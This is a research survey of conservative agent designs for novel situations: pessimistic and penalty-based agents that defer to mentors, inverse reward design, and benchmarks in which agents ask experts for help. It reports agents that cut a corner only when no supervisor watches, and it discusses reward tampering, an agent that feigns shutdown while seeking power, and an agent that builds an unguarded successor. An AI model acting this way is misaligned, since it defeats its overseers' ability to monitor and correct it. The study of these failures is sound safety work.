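Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that expects the worst of anything new in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It is meant for worlds that may contain traps and in which the same situation may never recur. Unlike Plaut's agent, it sees a reward at every step and keeps learning for as long as it runs.

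### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent considers many world models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Each model has a weight, which is the agent's degree of belief that the model is true. After every step, the agent uses Bayes' rule to shift belief towards models that predict well. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

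To choose an action, the agent adds models to a set, from most to least probable, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It evaluates each policy under every model in the set, on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps the lowest result, which Cohen and Hutter call the pessimistic value. The agent prefers the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

With invented numbers, a car that sees snow for the first time might hold these beliefs:

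| World model | Weight | Value of driving fast | Value of driving slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is like dry road | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Snow is slippery | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Any driving on snow ends in disaster | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

A car that averages over the models drives fast, because driving fast has an expected value of 0.655 and driving slowly 0.545. A pessimistic car with β = 0.6 also drives fast, because the dry-road model alone has more than 0.6 of the weight. At β = 0.9 the set also includes the slippery model. Driving fast then has a pessimistic value of 0.1 and driving slowly 0.5, so the car drives slowly. At β = 0.96 the set includes all three models and every policy has a pessimistic value of 0, so the car asks its mentor.

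The agent always defers to the mentor when its pessimistic value is 0. It may also defer when the mentor seems likely to do better than the agent's own cautious plan. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one possible mentor policy from its beliefs, then computes how well that policy would do in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action, so the agent defers more often when the mentor might earn much more.

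### A copy of the world in which novelty is fatal

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. Their main safety result is that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause a given event that has never happened before unless the mentor causes it first.

The proof uses a copy of the true world that behaves identically until the event occurs, after which every reward is 0. Before then, both worlds produce the same observations, so no evidence can favour either. If the copy starts with a thousandth of the true world's weight, it still has a thousandth after a million steps without the event. While the copy remains in the agent's set, any plan that immediately causes the event has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent picks a plan with a positive value or, if there is none, defers.

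The copy has to stay in the set for the agent's whole lifetime. Write w for the true world's starting weight and c for the copy's weight as a fraction of it. Bad luck in the observations can temporarily lower the true world's weight, but the probability that it ever falls to a hundredth of w is at most 1%. This leads to the bound

probability of failure ≤ (1 − β)/(c·w).

If w = 2^(−20), about one in a million, and c = 2^(−10), about one in a thousand, then keeping the probability of failure below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most about 9 × 10^(−12). Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of mentor-led experience beforehand could make w quite large. If that experience raised w to 1/2, β = 0.999995 would be enough.

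The designer only needs to bound how much computation it takes to recognise the event, not define the event itself. Cohen, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as michaelcohen (2020), gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of an event. The guarantee covers actions that cause an event immediately. Taking an action that makes the event likely later also counts as an event, but recognising it may take more computation than the designer allowed for.

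The agent can do more than imitate its mentor. In one example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 1/2. The agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time, however high β is. It is an open question whether the agent would also outperform people at complicated tasks. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that it would, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns.

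Cohen and Hutter also suggest that pessimism could discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose an operator types the reward into a computer. The agent might believe that the reward reflects the operator's satisfaction, or that it is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both possibilities would expect little reward from seizing it, since doing so would not satisfy the operator. They stress that this argument is only a plausible motivation, and that reassuring arguments should meet a higher standard than worrying ones.

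The main doubt is that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might do nothing. Cohen concedes in the post that this is unclear, and Rohin Shah replied there that the agent may end up always deferring to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good. Their own performance results hold only in the limit, and they don't estimate how long the agent takes to reach that performance.

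Averaging over beliefs led the agent in the digit task to call a boot a 3. Shah also gave an example of this problem, in which an agent encounters unfamiliar lava. If the good and bad possibilities for the lava average out to 0, the agent has no reason to go around it.

### An imaginary penalty

An agent can avoid the lava without worst-case planning if it still plans for the average outcome but believes it could lose much more than it could gain. Ebtekar and Cohen use this approach in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026). The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of −L is also possible, where L is a large number. An agent used to good rewards therefore sees little to gain from an untested scheme and much to lose.

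The agent usually acts for itself, choosing the policy with the highest expected value under all its world models together. It hands control to a mentor whenever that value is −1 or less. True rewards are never negative, so a value this low can only come from the agent's belief in the imaginary penalty.

Suppose the agent believes with probability p that it is about to receive −L at every step forever. Otherwise it can expect at most 1 per step. Ebtekar and Cohen scale values so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1, which gives

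value ≤ (1 − p)·1 + p·(−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p.

The right-hand side reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of lasting disaster is enough to trigger deferral. If the agent otherwise expects only 0.5 per step, 0.15% is enough. A penalty confined to the next step needs a higher probability to guarantee deferral. With a discount factor of 0.9, that step accounts for a tenth of the total value, so the probability must reach 2%.

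### Giving every possible world a weight

Without being told, the agent believes that snow might bring a penalty of −999. This belief comes from a Bayesian mixture, which is a weighted average of the predictions of many world models, with weights set by Bayes' rule.

Ebtekar and Cohen use the mixture behind AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. The mixture includes every world that a computer program can simulate, even one whose rules depend on chance or change over time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent learning from rewards, because its assumptions about the world are among the weakest possible. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat the wider theory, known as Universal AI, as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

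A world's starting weight depends on its description length, the number of bits in a program that simulates it. A 20-bit program has a weight of 2^(−20), and each additional bit halves the weight. The weight equals the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit, so simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones, but none is impossible.

Some of these programs stop producing output, so they predict only the beginning of a history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that researchers sometimes interpret the missing probability as a chance of death, and argue that total ignorance is an equally natural interpretation. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on deferral combines the chance that a reward will be missing with the chance that it will be negative.

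### Learning from mentors at random

An agent that only followed its own cautious plan might never discover that a mentor knows a better way to drive. Trying everything would eventually lead the agent into any trap, so Ebtekar and Cohen have it explore by handing control to the mentor at random. At step t, if the agent is in control, it starts a mentor-led period with probability t^(−1/3). The period lasts (ln t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.

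With γ = 0.9, the agent at step one million has a 1% chance of starting such a period, which lasts about 23 steps. At step one billion, the chance is 0.1% and the period lasts about 35 steps. On average, these periods put mentors in control for at most 35% of the first million steps and at most 0.7% of the first trillion.

If there are several mentors, the capability theorem compares the agent with the best of them. The agent's shortfall at each step is the value of following that mentor from the current situation minus the value of the agent's own behaviour, or zero if the difference is negative. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the expected sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) ln T, so the average squared shortfall goes to zero. The result requires that true rewards are never negative and that the agent has at least some fixed probability of choosing that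 mentor when it explores.

The constants in this bound are enormous. With one mentor, L = 999, γ = 0.9 and a weight of 2^(−20) for the true world, the leading term is about 6 × 10^7 × T^(2/3). No difference is greater than 1, so the sum can never exceed T, and the bound guarantees nothing more than that until T reaches about 2 × 10^23. An agent might catch up with its mentor far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Like Mentee's guarantee, the bound can also hold for an agent already in a trap, so the safety theorem has to deal with traps.

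### A lifetime limit on safety deferrals

A large penalty could make the agent so fearful that it never acts. Ebtekar and Cohen rule this out by proving that the expected number of steps on which the predicted value is −1 or less, over the agent's whole life, is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is the starting weight of the true world.

The proof limits the total probability the agent can give to bad rewards, and shows that each deferral adds a minimum amount to that total. Whenever the agent gives some probability to a negative reward and the reward turns out not to be negative, the models that predicted it lose weight and the true world gains weight. The total is limited because the true world's weight can't rise above 1. Summed over all steps, the probability the agent gives to the next reward being negative or missing is at most ln(1/w) in expectation. For rewards s steps ahead,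 the limit is s times as large. Averaging over future steps, weighted by the discount, gives an overall limit of ln(1/w)/(1 − γ). The predicted value can only fall to −1 if the discounted probability of a bad reward is at least 1/L, so every deferral adds at least 1/L to the total.

With w = 2^(−20), ln(1/w) is about 13.9. For γ = 0.9 the budget is about 139, and for L = 999 the limit is about 138,000 steps. A car making ten decisions a second would reach that limit in under four hours. Describing the real world would take far more than 20 bits, but the limit grows only in proportion to the description length. At a million bits it would be about 6.9 billion steps, or 22 years of continuous driving. If prior experience, such as supervised driving, had already raised w to 1/2, the limit would fall to about 6,900 steps.

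The budget argument works because it concerns only rewards a few steps ahead. An agent's confidence that *all* future rewards will be non-negative can grow more slowly than any computable function, so an agent that had to wait for such confidence might never act.

### Describing a moment by when to stop

The safety theorem needs a definition of novelty, and Ebtekar and Cohen base theirs on stopping complexity. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the idea with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take the Nth exit" needs about log₂ N bits, or about 20 bits for the millionth exit. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays the same length however far away the bridge is. The driver must be able to recognize the exit on reaching it, without knowing what lies ahead, so "the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed.

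The stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads it from the beginning and stops exactly at its end. Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced the underlying idea in *Universal probability-free prediction*, which studies prediction without statistical assumptions. They represented a law of nature by the sequences of observations that would refute it, so a law amounts to a rule for stopping when a violation appears.

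Novel moments have low stopping complexity. For a car that has driven for years, "stop when the ground first turns white" is a short program. An ordinary moment has no such landmark, so a program that stops there has to specify something like the number of the step. Repetition makes a moment less novel, because a program that stops "the 5,000th time the ground is white" has to include the number 5,000.

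The definition doesn't perfectly match everyday ideas of novelty. Every early step has low stopping complexity, since "stop at step 3" is a short instruction, and this seems reasonable for an inexperienced agent. But "stop at step one billion" is also fairly short, so a sufficiently fearful agent would defer there even if nothing unusual was happening.

Ebtekar and Cohen also define a stopping probability, the chance that a program written by coin flips stops at exactly a given point in the agent's history. If an 8-bit program stops there, the probability is at least 2^(−8), or about 0.4%. The stopping probabilities along any one history add up to at most 1, so the agent can't meet an unlimited number of highly novel moments.

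### From novelty to fear

The safety theorem shows that a high stopping probability implies a low predicted value. Its proof, like Cohen and Hutter's, uses altered copies of the world. Any world model that fits the agent's experience can be combined with a stopping program that runs alongside it. While the stopping program is still reading, the combined model gives the same rewards as the original. If the program stops, every later reward is −L.

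The mixture contains all these combined models because each one is a computer program. Combining the two parts takes a fixed number of extra bits, i, so the agent must assign lasting disaster a probability p of at least 2^(−i) times the stopping probability of the current moment. Substituting this into 1 − (L + 1)p gives the theorem. If the stopping probability is at least 2^(i+1)/(L + 1), the predicted value is −1 or less and a mentor takes over. The same reasoning applies to actions, so whenever the agent acts for itself, its action leads to a moment with a stopping probability below this threshold.

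A corollary expresses this in terms of events. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise an event from the agent's history. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that there is a constant C such that if

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

the agent's own policy never causes the event until a mentor has done so. This is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's result in two ways. It rules out the event completely instead of making it improbable, and it places no limit on how long the recognising program takes to run. The designer only needs an upper bound on K, so the event can be something nobody has thought of.

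One demonstration by a mentor may not be enough to let the agent copy it. The agent can cause the event for the nth time only if n log₂²(n + 1) exceeds L/2^(K + C). If L is 1,024 times the minimum, the event must have occurred 37 times before the agent can cause it.

For the car, the protection depends on which event we consider. If the event is "snow is visible", every snowy step counts as another occurrence, and at ten decisions a second the 38th comes in less than four seconds. From then on, the novelty of snow no longer guarantees that a mentor will be driving. "Accelerating on snow" is a separate event. If the mentors always slow down, it remains unprecedented however long the snow lasts, and a large enough L still prevents it.

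### What a larger penalty costs

Each additional bit needed to recognise an event doubles the required L. The limit on safety deferrals then doubles as well, and the leading part of the capability bound grows by a factor of four. The following figures use one mentor, γ = 0.9 and w = 2^(−20):

| L | Chance of lasting disaster that is sure to trigger deferral | Limit on safety deferrals (steps) | Largest whole-number K + C covered | Steps before the capability bound guarantees anything |
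|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2 | 1,200 | 3 | 4 × 10^11 |
| 999 | 0.002 | 138,000 | 9 | 2 × 10^23 |
| 999,999 | 0.000002 | 139 million | 19 | 2 × 10^41 |
| 2^100 | 1.6 × 10^(−30) | 1.8 × 10^32 | 100 | 10^186 |

With a penalty of 999, the safety theorem would require a stopping probability of at least 6.4% even if combining two programs took only 5 extra bits. It would then guarantee deferral only for moments that a program of three bits or fewer can pick out. A program that recognises a road accident would surely be longer than a hundred bits, which is about a dozen characters of ordinary text. At L = 2^100, the theorem would allow the agent to defer for safety at every step of any run that could ever take place.

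These are upper limits, and the agent could defer much less. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether any value of L is both safe enough and useful enough for real tasks. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a similar difficulty. With weights based on simplicity, each extra bit in an event's description roughly halves the weight of the world in which that event is fatal, so 1 − β has to halve too.

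### Replacing the ideal predictor

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because its mixture includes every possible program. They note that Cohen and Hutter's restriction to quickly recognisable events makes the agent computable but still very slow. They hope that neural networks already approximate this kind of prediction well enough for developers to adapt existing methods. In the earlier post, Cohen suggested training an adversary to look for a simple world model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad.

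An approximation would have to be extremely accurate. With L = 999, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the estimated chance of disaster changes the predicted value by 1, which could change whether the agent defers or carries on.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies what happens when a learned predictor replaces the ideal mixture. Training rewards the predictor for matching the mixture only in situations that occur in the data, so even a predictor with a perfect training score can predict anything in other situations. This is a serious problem for Golden Handcuffs, whose safety comes from predicting possible disaster in those other situations. A planner also tends to seek out situations where its predictor is too optimistic.

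Rare worlds add to the problem. Suwandi proved that the error in a world can grow in proportion to 2^K, where K is now the world's description length. For a 20-bit world, this is a factor of about a million. The error also grows with how much more often the agent visits a situation than the training data did. Both factors apply in some worlds, and making the predictor computable doesn't remove the extra error.

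A designer can compensate for a known error by raising the threshold for deferral, so that the approximate agent defers whenever the ideal one would. But limiting the error after a particular history takes a lot of resources if that history was improbable in training, and Suwandi proved that this is unavoidable. One of the paper's counterexamples also shows that an approximate agent can fail to avoid the event even if it defers exactly when the ideal one does.

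The choice of prior matters even for an ideal agent. Description length depends on the programming language, and the constant C in the corollary absorbs the difference, however large it is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recounts earlier results in which a badly chosen prior makes AIXI follow one policy forever, even a suboptimal one, as long as that policy earns a tolerable reward. The Golden Handcuffs agent has some protection from this because it spends random periods under a mentor, which expose it to behaviour it would not have chosen.

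### Good surprises, fallible mentors and successors

Because the agent treats all novelty alike, a large enough L also stops it from achieving good outcomes that its mentors could never have achieved, which might include a new treatment for a disease. Ebtekar and Cohen accept this limitation and suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided that formal verification can establish that those mentors are safe. The agent can still outperform its mentors by combining or repeating things they have done, as in the coin-flip example, but it cannot do so by bringing about a simple kind of outcome that is entirely new.

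Like Plaut's and Kosoy's guarantees, the corollary relies on safe mentors. Having several mentors makes safety harder to ensure, because each one inherits the situation left by the agent and the other mentors. A mentor who drives safely alone might not be safe when taking over halfway round an icy bend. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study how feasible safe mentoring is. They also point out that the first occurrence of a simple catastrophic event makes the agent yield immediately, so the mentor can then take precautions, including shutting the agent down.

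The agent usually plans as though it would never have to hand over control. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to an older proposal for an agent with an off switch, which plans as though the switch did nothing and so has no reason to protect it. But if that agent learns that its operator would scrap a machine whose switch fails, it may decide to pretend to be off when someone presses the switch, and seek power beforehand to avoid losing reward while pretending. Ebtekar and Cohen expect Golden Handcuffs to be more robust because the agent's own predictions trigger the handover.

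Ebtekar and Cohen have no solution for an agent that builds a successor without the safeguard, and they leave this problem to future work. A mentor who took control of the original agent might still be unable to stop the new one. In principle the corollary covers building a successor, like any other event, if L is large enough for a program that can recognise a successor. But a successor might look like ordinary software, so recognising it could take a long program.

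## Test worlds with unseen terrain, absent supervisors or an expert to ask

The theorems above concern agents with a perfect measure of similarity or beliefs about every computable world. To see how ordinary learning algorithms behave, researchers built small worlds where they could watch an agent fail and work out why. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, introduced a suite of these worlds.

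A gridworld is a board of cells, here at most ten by ten, on which the agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The designers also wrote a performance function for each world, which the agent never sees, to score the behaviour they wanted. In some worlds this function is identical to the reward, and the difficulty is earning that reward when conditions change. In others the two differ, so an agent can earn a high reward while behaving badly.

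### Lava, a supervisor and water

In the lava world, the agent must cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach the goal. It trains on a single layout, but in the test layouts the bridge has moved up or down by one cell. The performance function equals the reward.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were new at the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. In the test layouts, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5. Standing still for the whole episode would score −100, and crossing safely would score about 40. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

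An agent could pass this test by looking at where the lava is now and steering around it. It could also learn during training to take a route that stays as far from the lava as possible, which would still be safe after a small shift that the agent failed to notice. Keeping a wide margin is closer to caution, because small errors then do less harm. Training on many layouts would also help, but then the test layout would hardly be new.

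In the absent-supervisor world, a short route to the goal crosses a yellow tile. Stepping on the tile lowers the agent's reward by 30, but only if a supervisor is present. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether one is there. The performance function subtracts the 30 whether or not a supervisor is present.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the payoffs for a small version of this world. The long route always earns a visible reward of 41 and a hidden score of 41. Without a supervisor, the short route earns a visible reward of 47 and a hidden score of 17. An agent that takes the short route only when unsupervised averages 44 in visible reward and 29 in hidden score. In the 2017 experiments, both A2C and Rainbow learned this behaviour. Leike and colleagues had expected such failures because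 neither algorithm has any mechanism for pursuing a goal that the reward leaves out.

Risk aversion towards the unknown wouldn't help here either, because the agent has crossed the tile unsupervised many times, always received the same reward, and is no longer uncertain about it. The problem changes if unsupervised steps give no feedback. In *Parenting* (2019), a method for learning from human input, the agent trained only with a supervisor present and then moved to a world without one. It kept to the best policy in 96 of 100 trials and ran into a wall in the other four. Because it received no feedback in the new world, it kept the habit it had learned. If it had received the reward without the punishment, it would have learned that the tile was harmless.

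The third world tests safe exploration. A robot must cross an island to a goal without touching the water, which breaks it and ends the episode. At every step the robot receives its distance from the nearest water, and it must keep this distance above zero even while learning. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. Neither had a way to treat the distance as a constraint, so they did not use it.

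Language models have different strengths from older agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the worlds to text and tested four language models from 2025 on them, without explaining the goals or dangers. Without practice, all four scored between 43.7 and 46.0 on the island, where the maximum is about 45. In the lava world, where the maximum is about 40, they scored between −54.7 and −6.5. In the world where the supervisor was sometimes absent, their visible scores were 14.8 to 28.1, but their performance scores were only 0.4 to 13.4.

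These models correctly identified the cells marked "L" as lava, so the danger was marked for them. At least one lava failure came from poor spatial reasoning. GPT-5-mini moved up while still beneath a lava cell because its reasoning wrongly placed it in line with the gap. A low score in this world can therefore come from poor spatial reasoning as well as from a lack of caution.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning. This worked well in the lava world, but on the island most of them learned to walk into the water. Drowning early takes fewer steps than wandering for the whole episode. The largest model (14 billion parameters) reached about 40 in visible reward and 25 in hidden score when the supervisor was sometimes absent.

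### Treating a stated reward as evidence

In the lava world, the agent had encountered lava in training. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied terrain that the designer had not considered. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target across dirt and grass, avoiding grass where possible. She leaves out lava because she doesn't expect any. A robot that takes her reward literally will give lava whatever value her formula happens to produce, and may drive into it.

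They have the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. They assume she probably chose a reward that leads to behaviour she would truly consider good on the map she had in mind. The robot can then learn from her choice how she values dirt and grass, but not how she values lava.

The reward for a route is a weighted sum, with one weight for each type of terrain. Write w for a possible set of true weights, and φ for the average amount of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows Alice's stated reward on the training map. The value of that behaviour to Alice is w·φ, the sum of each weight times its amount. Bayes' rule gives

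P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

P(w) is the robot's prior belief, and β is higher when Alice is better at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written, each with its own φ. Dividing by Z(w) stops the robot from favouring weights that make all behaviour look good.

The training map contains no lava, so every possible φ has a zero for lava. The weight of lava then affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). If lava is independent of the other terrains in the robot's prior, the robot's beliefs about lava do not change.

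Suppose each cell of dirt has a weight of −1, and the robot considers three weights for lava equally likely. It can go straight across four cells of dirt and one of lava, or take a detour over eight cells of dirt:

| Weight of lava | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +8 | +4 | −8 |
| Average result | −4.7 | −8 |
| Worst result | −14 | −8 |

A robot that plans using the average of its beliefs about the reward weights drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample sets of weights from those beliefs and plan for the worst of them, which resembles the k-of-N rule with k = 1. They found it more reliable to choose the worst weights separately for each cell than once for the whole route, because each dangerous terrain then needs a low weight in at least one sample, rather than all of them needing low weights in the same sample.

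### What happened in Lavaland

The experiments tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot could identify each terrain, including lava, but had no reliable reward weight for lava. A second version had two sensors that always agreed in training. In testing, lava gave a grass reading on one sensor and a target reading on the other. The robot that inferred Alice's intentions touched lava less often than the literal robot in both versions. In the second, it headed for a target on which both sensors agreed, because the training data could not show which sensor Alice's reward should depend on.

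Two harder versions removed the lava label. Instead, each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer's reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the designer fitted a linear reward directly to the numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the inferring robot avoided lava about as well as in the simple versions. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. A map has many lava cells, and misclassifying just one of them as the target is enough to attract the robot. If each of 20 lava cells had an independent 5% chance of being misclassified this way, the chance of at least one mistake would be 64%.

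Like the Golden Handcuffs agent, the robot misses good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In the table above, it would take the detour even if the unknown cell were a new footbridge. Its choice depends on the length of the detour and the worst weight that its prior includes. If the detour were 15 cells long, it would take the straight route, even if the cell were lava. With a worst weight of −3 instead of −10, it would cross the lava to avoid a detour of only eight cells.

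The exact form of risk aversion also matters. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled weights. Taken literally, that would rule out terrain worth 5 under some weights and 10 under others, even if the only alternative were worth 1 under all of them. A planner that maximises the worst-case reward would choose the first terrain, because its reward is at least 5.

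A worst-case planner also needs a reference point, because different reward functions can have different zero points. Adding the same amount to every route's value under one reward function doesn't change which route has the best average, but it can change which reward function looks worst. If the designer fixes the value of one action at zero under every sampled reward function, the planner will choose that action unless another has a higher value under all of them. If the starting position is set to zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when very uncertain. In Lavaland, the best results came from using the average terrain from training as the reference, which favours routes similar to those Alice had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best reference to vary between situations.

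They suggest that the robot could ask the designer about unfamiliar terrain instead of always avoiding it. The robot would then need to work out which situations are worth asking about.

### Asking an expert about a misplaced coin

In the standard training levels of the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right. If it appears in the middle of a test level, the agent usually ignores it and carries on to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to collect it anywhere. This works if the designer foresees that the coin might move.

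In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) kept the standard training and let the agent ask an expert for help in the test levels. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in varied places. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin for a given rate of asking.

They first tried five measures of how unsure the agent was about its next move. One was the probability of its most likely action, and another was entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions. The agent asked for help when the measure was unusual compared with training. All five did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. However, the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin.

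Trinh and colleagues then used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and flags those that land far away. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the scene than on the raw image, in which the coin occupies few pixels. But Plaut reported that even the better detector did no better than asking for help at random, which significantly outperformed the five measures of doubt. This is probably because an agent that asks at random gets some help early in the level, before it has passed the coin.

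To find out how much better a rule could be, they trained two policies directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone. The policy given the raw image handed control to the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal representation did so less often with the coin present, on 6.1% of steps compared with 13.4%. It had learned to hand over control near ledges, where the coin often was.

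This suggests that the agent's internal representation left out the coin. Running to the right had always been enough to earn the reward, so the agent had no need to learn what a coin looked like. A detector that relies on that representation can't register that the coin has moved, however well it measures uncertainty. Plaut's robot with the vase has the same problem, and CoinRun shows that it can arise in an ordinary trained agent.

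Random asking may not work as well in more dangerous tasks as it did in CoinRun, where the expert can steer the agent at many points before it reaches the coin. If a car has one critical decision to make on an icy bend and asks for help on a random 10% of steps, it has a 90% chance of making that decision without help.

### Nineteen worlds with an expert on call

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, extended the comparison to many more tasks. It tested 23 methods across 19 environments in a benchmark called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". At each step, a rule decides whether a novice or an expert acts, so the novice can also take control back. The novice has mastered the training tasks but has never worked with the expert. The journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls this setting YRC-0.

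Three environments are simple grids, eleven are video games and five are tasks for a simulated robot arm. The test tasks are harder or less familiar than the training tasks. For example, a grid with a locked door grows from 5 by 5 in training to 8 by 8 in testing, and the robot arm has to handle objects with new shapes and colours.

Each step of help reduces the agent's reward by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert averages 0.1 per step and α is 0.5, each step of help subtracts 0.05. With α = 1, an agent that always asks ends up with about zero reward. Danesh and colleagues scored each rule across the range of α from 0 to 1, because users differ in how much they value an expert's time.

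Most of the rules compare a measure of the novice's confidence with a threshold. Others apply Deep SVDD to the scene, the novice's internal representation, its action probabilities or some combination of these. The threshold has to be set before the novice has access to either the expert or the test tasks, so Danesh and colleagues chose it by simulating the setup on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the real novice as the expert.

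No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking the expert at random, with a frequency tuned in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Confidence measures significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten.

To estimate the best possible rule, Danesh and colleagues again trained policies on the test tasks with the expert present. The ordinary methods came close to this standard in only three environments: the locked door, a grid with a gap in a wall of lava, and a climbing game. They suggest that the lava grid was easy because the novice's confidence dropped sharply near the lava. The shortfall was much larger on the robot-arm tasks. On the box-packing task, the best ordinary method scored 0.73, while the weakest policy trained on the test tasks scored 0.83. On the other four arm tasks, the policies trained on the test tasks scored higher by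 at least 20.9% to 40.3%, depending on the task.

They then looked for the cause of the shortfall. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test tasks made little difference in most environments, but replacing the threshold rules with neural networks trained on the test tasks brought large gains in ten. So a single cutoff on a single number seems too simple to capture when help is useful. Among the policies trained on the test tasks, those given the raw scene outperformed those given only the novice's internal signals in 15 of the 19 environments, much as in CoinRun.

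### Coding agents that need to ask

Trinh later helped create a benchmark for language models, which can ask questions in words. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of essential information removed or obscured. The agent can ask a simulated human, who answers only if the question targets one of the gaps. Most gaps become apparent only once the agent starts work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 63% to 11%.

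To discourage constant questions, the benchmark scores an agent by the harmonic mean of the share of gaps it resolves and the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions scores only 14.5%.

When given all the information, models solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 64–88% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, the best results were 38% and 12%. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from May, put the overall ceiling at around 30%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 15% of the gaps in the information, while Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 60%, but more than half of its questions were irrelevant.

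Elfeki and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model using a reward based on this score. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and databases. A wrong guess only makes the agent fail its task, so the benchmark measures whether agents notice missing information more than whether they avoid harm.

### What the designers had to build in

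These worlds differ in how much of the danger the agent has already met, and in what help the designers supply:

| World | Experience of the danger in training | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Lava world | Lava, in a slightly different place | One training layout, with rewards |
| Absent supervisor | A punishment in supervised episodes | A visible sign of whether anyone is watching |
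| Island | Water, from the first episode | The distance to water at every step |
| Lavaland | None | The training map, a prior over rewards and a reference point |
| YRC-Bench | Easier versions of the test tasks | An expert and an estimate of the novice's test performance |

Only Lavaland tests the agent on terrain it has never seen, like a car meeting snow for the first time. The robot's caution there comes largely from choices made by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who gave it a prior in which unknown terrain might be terrible and a form of reward simple enough for Bayes' rule to work. They acknowledge that if the robot saw terrain only as colour values, probably no linear reward would represent what Alice wanted. The inference also requires solving a planning problem for many possible rewards, which is slow in a large world.

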